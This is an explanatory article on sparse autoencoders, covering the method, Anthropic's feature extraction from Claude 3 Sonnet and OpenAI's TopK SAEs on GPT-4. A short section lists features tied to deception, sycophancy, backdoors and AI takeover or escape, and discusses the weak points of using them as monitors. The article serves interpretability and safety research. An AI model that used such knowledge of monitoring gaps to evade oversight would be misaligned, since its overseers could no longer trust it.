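# Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, Golden Gate Claude, and their influence on interpretability research

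## What sparse autoencoders do, and what was in doubt before May 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one into parts that people can try to read. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In May 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that it had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which it was then offering to customers. OpenAI reported similar work on GPT-4 in June. For 24 hours, Anthropic also let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had amplified a part that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Earlier published work had dealt with much smaller models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one.

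### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass information to each other through a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

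Layers also contain neurons, units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network by examining its neurons one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The individual dimensions of the residual stream are no easier to interpret. They have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

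Most SAE work starts from two hypotheses about how networks represent concepts. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation extending further in that direction represents the concept more strongly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a famous result on word vectors as evidence: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

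According to the superposition hypothesis, a network also stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions causes interference, because a concept that is strongly present also produces a faint trace of every concept whose direction overlaps with its own. If each concept is rare, though, any two are seldom present at once, and the network can filter out the faint traces.

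Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in tiny networks trained to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The experiment proves that superposition can occur, but the team thought it "very unclear" how much of the result would generalize to real networks. Some researchers have since argued that superposition is the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons.

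If the hypothesis is right, it also suggests a remedy. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had long known that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if nearly all of the long list's entries are zero.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. This list is the sparse code. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation from the code. A feature is one unit of the SAE together with its direction in activation space, and the feature's own activation is its entry in the code. (Researchers also use "feature" for the concepts that the model itself may store, and whether the two coincide is a matter of dispute.)

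Suppose a model computes the three-number activation (2.1, 1.2, 1.5) at a token in a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, and an SAE has six features. For each feature, the encoder multiplies each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and sums the products. It then adds a learned bias and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | Bias | Feature activation |
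|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0, 0) | 2.10 | −0.10 | 2.0 |
| San Francisco | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.92 | +0.08 | 2.0 |
| French text | (0, 1, 0) | 1.20 | −1.30 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, 0, 1) | 1.50 | −1.60 | 0 |
| Legal language | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Recipes | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.78 | −0.10 | 0 |

The row for French text shows interference. The sentence contains no French, but the weighted sum is 1.2 because the French direction overlaps with the San Francisco direction. The bias filters out this interference.

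The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results: 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.2, 1.6). The difference between this sum and the true activation is the reconstruction error, (0.1, 0, −0.1), which has a squared length of 0.02.

A perfect reconstruction was available. Set bridges to 2.1, French text to 1.2 and computer code to 1.5, and the error falls to zero. But that code reports French and programming in a sentence that has neither. With more features than dimensions there are endless exact codes, and nearly all of them are meaningless, so an SAE that learned from the error alone would have no reason to settle on a readable one. Training therefore adds a charge for activity:

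loss = (squared length of the reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

With λ at 0.5, the two-feature code has a loss of 0.02 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.02. The exact code has a higher loss, 0 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.40, so training favors the two-feature code. Anthropic used a close variant of this objective on Claude. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on a token.

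The penalty can also be too high. At λ = 3, the two-feature code has a loss of 12.02, while switching every feature off gives a loss of only 8.10. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge looked for the right range in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from directions they had chosen themselves, so they could check whether the SAE found them. Somewhat to their surprise, it recovered the true directions across almost a tenfold range of penalties. Low reconstruction error did not guarantee success, since an SAE with too small a penalty rebuilt the data well but still learned the wrong directions.

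Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so researchers can't check their results against them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty and found a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink in the curve to suggest a natural place to stop. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose an activation.

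Features don't come with names, so a person or another language model has to look at the text on which a feature is active and propose a description. Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 writes a description from a few samples, and a second model uses it to predict the feature's activation on other samples. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

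### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers already had simpler tools for working with directions, but these require someone to pick a concept in advance. One is the linear probe, a classifier that detects a single chosen concept. The researcher collects labeled examples, such as true and false statements, records the model's activations on them, and fits a weighted sum of the activation values that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they can only confirm structure that the researcher already had in mind, as *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out.

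Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behavior rather than to read its activations. Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe a typical case with GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Subtracting the model's activation on "Calm" from its activation on "Anger" gives a steering vector. Adding that vector to the residual stream while the model continues the phrase "I think you're" makes the continuations angry.

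An SAE needs no labels and no concept chosen beforehand. It takes much more compute to train than methods that need them, but it produces a catalogue of features that might include some nobody thought to look for.

### From neuroscience to language models

Dictionary learning, the idea behind SAEs, is older than language models. It treats each piece of data as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and learns the dictionary from the data. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in the 1990s to study the visual cortex. Other researchers later trained SAEs directly on images and obtained features such as edges, as *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recounts. Others applied dictionary learning to word vectors.

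Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied the approach to a transformer in 2021. They learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. One entry marked the word "left" in the sense of "departed". At the bottom of the network, it did not separate that sense from the others. By layer 4 it did so almost perfectly, and a classifier using only this entry's activation scored 96.5 out of 100 at identifying the verb, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. Other entries marked patterns that no one would have designed a probe to find, such as measurements with a conversion in brackets, as in "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)".

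*Toy Models of Superposition* gave the technique a new purpose the following year. If networks store concepts in superposition, a large enough dictionary might list them all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues hoped a full list would let researchers show that a model contains no machinery for, say, deliberate deception. The method in the Conjecture report that followed worked on artificial data, but its results on a small language model looked different enough that Sharkey and his coauthors called for more experiments.

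Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the stronger case. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 and 410 million parameters. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. In the smaller model, the SAE features scored higher for interpretability than individual dimensions, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. The reconstructions also lost information that the model used. When the team substituted them for the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

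Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a much simpler model in far more detail, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations, and most of their analysis concerns a run with 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar. When the team held a feature at a high value while the model wrote, the text changed to match the feature's description. The SAE is trained without information about how activations affect the model's output, so this match is evidence that the model uses the feature.

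To find out whether such cases were typical, a member of the team scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not even guess at a meaning. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Apart from features for single tokens, they could make little sense of the results, so the structure they had found in the original model did not merely reflect the text.

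The experiment also revealed lasting problems. Larger SAEs split features into finer ones. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, the next had three, and the one after that had many more. It was unclear whether any size was correct. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction reduced the model's prediction accuracy 21% as much as deleting them did. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

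### The doubt about scale

A one-layer model is an unusually easy test for this method. Its features affect the output almost linearly, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this makes a description in terms of directions more likely to succeed there than in a deeper network. They found the results on Pythia somewhat reassuring, but those models were also tiny by commercial standards.

Training an SAE on a large model could also cost more than training the model itself. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features for every neuron, trained on one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Many concepts are so rare that the SAE might need to be trained on a substantial part of the large model's training text. Nobody had a formula for how the number of features or the amount of data should grow with the model, and there was no agreed measure of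 an SAE's quality, which left the team, in their words, "wandering in the dark".

Anthropic was still optimistic in public. Its October 2023 announcement of the paper, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, described the next main obstacle as one of "engineering rather than science". Outside the company, Conmy and Nanda were unsure how useful SAEs, or any research of this kind, would be for safety. Their own trial on GPT-2 XL gave mixed results. A single SAE feature for anger steered the model better than the original steering vector did, but a set of hand-picked features for weddings did much worse.

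*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a major earlier concern that the method "might not scale feasibly to state-of-the-art transformers" and would therefore be "unable to practically contribute to AI safety". Anthropic hoped the obstacle was engineering, but it might have been some deeper difference in how large models operate, and experiments on small models could not settle the question.

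## How Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet

To test whether sparse autoencoders would work at scale, Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized Claude 3 model, released on March 4, 2024. The team studied the version that customers used, which had already been fine-tuned from a text predictor into an assistant. Templeton and colleagues published the results on Anthropic's website on May 21, 2024, but did not add the paper to arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, until May 2026.

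Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiments because Sonnet's weights are private. The team also withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competition.

### Rebuilding Sonnet's activations

The team took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than the layers of neurons that write to it, so SAEs trained on it need less compute. The team also expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract concepts, and they hoped to reduce a problem they call cross-layer superposition. If a model spreads its representation of one concept over several layers, an SAE trained on one layer's output would capture only a fragment. The residual stream is the sum of everything earlier layers have written to it, so it combines those fragments.

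Before training, the team multiplied all the activations by a single constant, chosen so that their average squared length equaled the number of dimensions. Models of different sizes produce activations of different lengths, so without this step the same sparsity penalty would have a stronger effect on some models than on others. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, describes the full training procedure.

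For a scaled activation **x**, the encoder computes the activation *f* of each feature *i*:

f_i(**x**) = ReLU(**e**_i · **x** + b_i)

Here **e**_i is the feature's encoder direction, b_i is its bias, and ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. With **d**_i as the feature's decoder direction and **c** as a learned constant vector, the reconstruction is:

**x̂** = **c** + Σ f_i(**x**) **d**_i

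Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the activations:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ f_i(**x**) ‖**d**_i‖

These are nearly the same operations as in the Golden Gate Bridge example above. The main addition is the last factor in the penalty, ‖**d**_i‖, the length of the feature's decoder direction. Without it, an SAE could reduce its penalty without becoming sparser. The bridges feature in the example had an activation of 2.0 and a direction of length 1. An activation of 0.2 and a direction of length 10 would contribute the same vector to the reconstruction, but without the length factor, its penalty would be only a tenth as large.

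In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had closed this loophole by fixing every direction at length 1. Penalizing the product of activation and length also closes it, and lets the lengths vary during training. Anthropic's team believed this was their most important change to the method since 2023. After training, they rescaled every direction to length 1 and treated the product as the feature's activation.

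For Sonnet, the team set the sparsity weight λ to 5. Their tests on a four-layer model, using SAEs with 131,072 features, show the effects of this choice. In the last column, 100% would mean that the model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstructions as from its own activations.

| λ | Features active per token | Normalized reconstruction error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
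| 2 | 82 | 10% | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 16% | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 25% | 84% |

No principle determines which row is best. The team chose the value that gave them the most useful features to study.

Any penalty of this kind also causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE makes each feature's activation slightly weaker than its true strength. This happens because the penalty grows with activation. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, where λ was 0.5, the true strength along the bridges direction was 2.1, but the loss is lowest when the feature's activation is 1.85. Templeton and colleagues thought shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. They had tried a different penalty, which improved the usual measures but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they did not understand.

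### Choosing the size

A larger SAE can represent more concepts, but the computing power needed to train it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Since the team used each piece of data only once, more steps also meant more data. To decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between features and steps, they trained many SAEs with different numbers of each and recorded the loss of each SAE.

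The results followed scaling laws, formulas like those AI companies already used to plan language model training. When compute was divided optimally between the number of features and the number of training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law, with each doubling of compute reducing it by about the same proportion. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to set the length of the largest run and to estimate a suitable learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the SAE. According to Anthropic's announcement, this let the team tune the method at an affordable scale before moving to Sonnet.

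The team wanted features that people could understand, and the loss that the formulas predict is only a proxy for that. SAEs with a low loss tended to have more interpretable features, but Anthropic warned in its April notes that this relationship was imperfect and might break down at sufficient scale. Two SAEs could also have almost the same loss and still describe a token in noticeably different ways. Anthropic reported cases in which training for twice as long with half as many features changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but cut the number of active features by 30%.

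The team trained three SAEs on Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| SAE | Features | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. The same recipe had left fewer than 1% of features dead at smaller sizes, and the team had not used any of the existing remedies for dead features, though OpenAI did a few weeks later. Some of the dead features may just have been rare, since a feature for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably not activate in a sample of 10 million.

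In each of the three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. In the LessWrong post *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Joel Burget (2024) pointed out that the usual rule of thumb was 20 to 100 active features. Joseph Bloom, another SAE researcher, replied that the right number might depend on the size of the model and that nobody knew what it was.

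The SAEs were very large. Each feature needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and each direction has one parameter for every dimension of the residual stream. Anthropic did not disclose the number of dimensions, but one commenter on LessWrong guessed about 8,200. If that guess is right, the largest SAE used about 550 billion parameters to describe a single point in the model.

### Testing whether people can read the features

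Templeton and colleagues began with four features that seemed easy to describe. These responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. The team wanted to know whether each concept was present whenever its feature was active, a property they called specificity.

They gave Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the Claude 3 family, about 1,000 activations of each feature and asked it to score them from 0 to 3:

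| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the marked text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the marked text, or related to what surrounds it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the marked text |

When a feature was strongly active, the text almost always matched its description, but the match was weaker when the feature was only weakly active. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions for routing parts through holes in a machine. The team suggested that Sonnet might use weak activations to represent uncertainty or a loose association, that the SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, or that the description might be slightly wrong.

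Weak activations are also by far the most common. The SAE researcher Robert_AIZI made this his main criticism in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post from June 2024. He noted that the bridge feature scored 0 on Anthropic's own scale at its median activation. He read the graph as showing that the name fitted fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. Burget thought one could trust the features only when they activated above 30 or 40% of their maximum.

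Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behavior, and that setting very weak ones to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. That is a reasonable defense of the features' names, but it doesn't help much with monitoring. Robert_AIZI pointed out that an alarm triggered by any activation of a feature would give too many false positives, while an alarm with a high threshold would miss real cases.

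The team had picked the four features for their simplicity and warned that they were not representative. For a fairer test, they drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and scored both groups by the describe-and-predict method that Cunningham and colleagues had used. Claude 3 Opus did both the describing and the predicting, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. Random features also scored higher on the 0-to-3 scale than neurons from the preceding layer. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence about the typical feature, though the sample is small for a collection of millions, and neurons were already known to be hard to read.

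The team checked whether the SAE was just finding individual neurons, which researchers could have examined directly, by comparing a random subset of features from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which the team regarded as weak. Robert_AIZI found 0.3 strangely high, because his simulations of unrelated neurons and features never produced a correlation above 0.02. The two positions are compatible, since a correlation of 0.3 is far more than chance would produce but means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature, too little to substitute for it.

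### Other languages, images and missed cases

The bridge feature also activated on text unlike most of what the team had used to describe it. The team took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Many features were active on almost any image, so the team filtered out those that also responded to a photograph of Taylor Swift, after which the bridge feature ranked first. The team found the response to images encouraging for safety, since a tool that works only on familiar inputs would be little help when a model does something unexpected. However, they had chosen the example images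 by hand.

Sensitivity, unlike specificity, is whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present. A bridge feature that missed half of all mentions of the bridge could still have perfect specificity. Templeton and colleagues said sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept.

Anthropic's team tested the features again in the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model, to search 160,000 short passages for each of the four concepts. The search found too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The team concluded that the other three features did not perfectly match the concepts they were named after, and found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic.

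*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) later tested sensitivity on a larger scale, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for its small Gemma 2 model. For each feature, a language model read 15 passages on which the feature was active and wrote 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new passages on which it was active. Most features in an SAE with a million features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 that had scored highly for interpretability, 82 were inactive on at least half of the new passages, and 23 on at least four-fifths.

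Human judges rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine examples, so poor passages do not explain the failures. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider. They had to exclude rare features and those that depend on long stretches of text, so they may have tested the easier cases. If the trend holds for Claude, a larger SAE would capture more concepts, but its features would on average detect them less reliably.

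### A feature for errors in code

Some of Sonnet's features represented concepts much more abstract than a bridge. Templeton and colleagues noticed one that was active on a short Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". They then tried several narrower explanations for its activity.

The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two very different programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on directions in ordinary English that told someone to "turn rihgt", so it did not detect typing errors in general. It also responded to code errors other than misspellings, such as dividing by zero or passing a function a value it could not accept. In the wider dataset, the team found it active on programs that ran past the end of an array, wrote to invalid memory or asserted that 1 equals 2.

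The team concluded that the feature represented a broad variety of errors in code. When they clamped it to a high value, Sonnet reported errors in correct programs, which suggests that the model uses the feature as well as computing it. They had not shown that the feature covered every kind of error, and they suspected that many other features represented particular kinds.

Another feature was active on functions that perform addition, whatever their names. It responded to a function called "bar" when the function added two numbers, and stopped responding when the team changed the code to multiply them. When "bar" just called a second function, the feature was active only if the second function added. A list of words could not detect this, because it depends on what the program does. These case studies are more thorough than the automatic scores, but each took a lot of human work, and the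 team chose the features because they were interesting.

### Mapping the catalogue

The team could not read all the features because there were millions. They measured how closely the features' directions aligned and found that features with similar directions usually had related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were farther still. Anthropic's announcement listed other nearby features, including ones for the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco.

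The features also split as the SAEs grew, as they had in the one-layer model. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M SAE corresponded to two in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE. Larger SAEs also added new subjects. The 4M and 34M SAEs had a group of features about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the 1M SAE.

Other features represented famous people, countries, elements of programming syntax and positions in a list. The features' labels did not always match what they responded to. Templeton and colleagues presented the country features as responding to descriptions of a country as well as its name. But Burget noticed that the Rwanda feature did not respond to the word "Rwanda" in the published examples, and doubted that it was a Rwanda feature.

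The team also looked for signs that Sonnet uses features as intermediate steps in its reasoning. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A person would reach the answer, Sacramento, by going from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California and its capital. The team set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

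Looking only at the most active features would have missed this, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. The team admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the influential features mostly reflected the words of the question or the upcoming answer, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened in other layers.

### What the largest SAE missed

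Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the 34M SAE.

To study which concepts had features, Anthropic's researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming each concept, took the five most active features on the last token and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept. Common concepts usually had a feature, and rare ones usually did not.

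In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M SAE, which had 12 million live features, that frequency was about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

More features would also require more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. A billion live features is about 83 times as many as the 34M SAE had. Training an SAE that large on 83 times the data, with the same share of dead features, would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

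A sparse autoencoder can retain some information about a concept even if it has no feature for it. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State might together identify New York City. The frequency estimates were also rough, because the team counted appearances of each name in a sample of text, so the count for the element lead included other uses of the word.

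Chris Olah, who guided the research, suggested in Anthropic's July notes that most of a model's features might be so rare that researchers could never extract them individually. The largest SAE had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about individual coffee shops and street corners. Olah supposed that each neighborhood had at least a hundred such places, which implied at least a hundred times as many features. He compared these missing features to dark matter, but left open the possibility of a far more efficient way to extract them.

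### Features related to safety

Anthropic studies interpretability mainly for safety, so the team searched for features connected with harmful behavior and found a wide variety. They usually began with a prompt about a relevant subject and looked at which features were most active. To narrow the results, they compared several prompts, including some on unrelated subjects, and sometimes had Claude write the examples.

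| Area | What the features respond to |
|---|---|
| Computer security | Vulnerable code; backdoors; phishing |
| Bias | Slurs; racist claims about crime; discussion of gender imbalance in professions |
| Sycophancy | Extravagant praise; sarcastic praise; expressions of empathy |
| Deception and power | Secrecy; manipulation; hiding one's strength until the right moment; plans to take over the world |
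| Dangerous activities | Scam emails; making illegal drugs; biological weapons |
| AI and the assistant | AI that improves itself or escapes control; dialogue with an assistant |

The backdoor feature also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive concealed inside.

The team warned readers not to infer too much from the list. Sonnet had learned from a vast amount of text about betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so it was unsurprising that it could represent them. Knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from actually lying. Asking Sonnet about itself activated features for robots, ghosts and AI that threatens humanity, but a model might use the last of these to explain that it is harmless.

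Templeton and colleagues said they had not shown any of the features to be "*actually* useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful. They compared a few features with probes built from the same handful of examples, but did not consider the comparison rigorous.

For safety work, it also matters whether an SAE reliably finds a particular feature. Robert_AIZI took the 22 features from the 1M SAE in the paper's longer list of safety features and looked for related ones from the 34M SAE. He found matches for only seven, although the second SAE was 32 times as large, and took this as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. Anthropic had published only a selection of the features, which weakens this evidence. One commenter was 80% confident that a search of the full 34M catalogue would find at least some of the missing features, but nobody outside the company could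 check.

### Problems the team left open

As with small models, the most basic difficulty was that nobody had a correct description to check the results against. The team could measure precisely how the loss fell with more compute, but could not tell whether a lower loss brought them closer to what they cared about.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. Finding all of them in every layer with the same method would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. Burget gave the rough example of a model with 100 layers, for which a team would have to do all of this work, including the analysis, 100 times. Anthropic's announcement described the features found as "a small subset" of the concepts Sonnet had learned and said that finding a full set would be prohibitively expensive. Templeton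 and colleagues suggested SAE designs that need less compute and ways of learning rare features from less data.

Other gaps came from the choice of data and layer. The training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers, a limitation the team considered superficial and easy to correct. They were more worried about cross-layer superposition. If Sonnet finishes representing a concept in later layers, an SAE trained on the middle layer will find only part of it. The team called this problem "very fundamental" and did not know how to solve it.

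## How OpenAI scaled the method to GPT-4

On June 6, 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic published its results on Claude, OpenAI announced that it had trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) addressed two problems that Anthropic's team had run into: the sparsity penalty weakened every feature's activation, and most features in the largest SAE were dead. They also proposed new ways to evaluate SAEs, one of which suggested that their own SAE had missed much of GPT-4.

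Like Anthropic, OpenAI's team worked on the residual stream, but at a point five-sixths of the way through the model. They expected that layer to contain many features without being specialized for predicting the next token. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledged might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

### Replacing the sparsity penalty

Gao and colleagues dropped the charge for activity and set a fixed limit instead. Their encoder computes a weighted sum for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. This step, TopK, comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The whole method takes three lines:

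**z** = TopK(W_enc(**x** − **b**))

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²

Here **x** is the model's activation, **z** is the sparse code and **b** is a learned constant vector. The matrices W_enc and W_dec contain every feature's encoder and decoder directions. The loss contains only the reconstruction error.

In the Golden Gate Bridge example above, TopK with *k* = 2 would keep the features with the two largest weighted sums, bridges (2.10) and San Francisco (1.92), and drop the rest. This limit rules out the meaningless code that rebuilt the activation perfectly, because that code needed three features. The two remaining features also keep their full strength, whereas the penalty would have shrunk the bridges feature from 2.10 to 1.85. The reconstruction is about (2.10, 1.15, 1.54), with a squared error of 0.004, compared with 0.02 for the code in the original example.

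To check that TopK prevents shrinkage in practice, the team took trained SAEs, kept the same features active on each token, and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with a penalty, these values tended to be higher than the encoder's, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. But correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of SAE, so TopK must also have some other advantage, perhaps in which features it learns or selects.

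TopK also saved work, because the team could choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. At equal sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with the usual penalty, and the advantage grew as the SAEs got larger. Google DeepMind's gated SAE did about as well as TopK in one of the comparisons.

The limit has drawbacks. Every token gets exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated the text is, which the team thought was probably not ideal. An SAE trained for one value of *k* also works poorly at much larger values. Researchers still have to choose *k*, and in a LessWrong discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a co-author said the team didn't yet know which value made features most interpretable and recommended training several SAEs.

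### Keeping features alive

A feature that never reaches the top *k* has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal. In a test on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, up to 90% of the features in a 2-million-feature SAE died without preventive measures. Gao and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the reduction in dead features.

One was to initialize the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so that each feature's encoder and decoder directions started out parallel. Each feature therefore begins by responding to the same direction it helps reconstruct, though the two directions can diverge during training.

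The other change is an auxiliary loss that gives dead features a job. During training, the team marked a feature as dead if it had not activated for about 10 million tokens. At each step, they took the dead features with the largest weighted sums, typically 512 of them, and had these try to rebuild the part of the activation that the live features had missed. With **e** for that missing part and **ê** for the dead features' attempt at it, the full loss becomes:

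loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + (1/32) × ‖**e** − **ê**‖²

This increased training compute by only about 10%. The team trained the 16-million-feature SAE on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its features were dead. It had about 15 million live features, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's largest SAE, which had started with twice as many features.

OpenAI's team adopted Anthropic's definition of a dead feature, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a live feature may not be meaningful. The auxiliary loss also uses the same 10-million-token threshold as the count of dead features, so it acts directly on the number the team reported. It might discourage features for concepts rarer than that, and Anthropic's experience with London boroughs suggests that large SAEs lack features for rare concepts.

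To train an SAE of this size, the team split it into 512 parts across many processors and wrote code to skip multiplications by zero. They estimated that a simple implementation could have been ten times slower at the largest scale.

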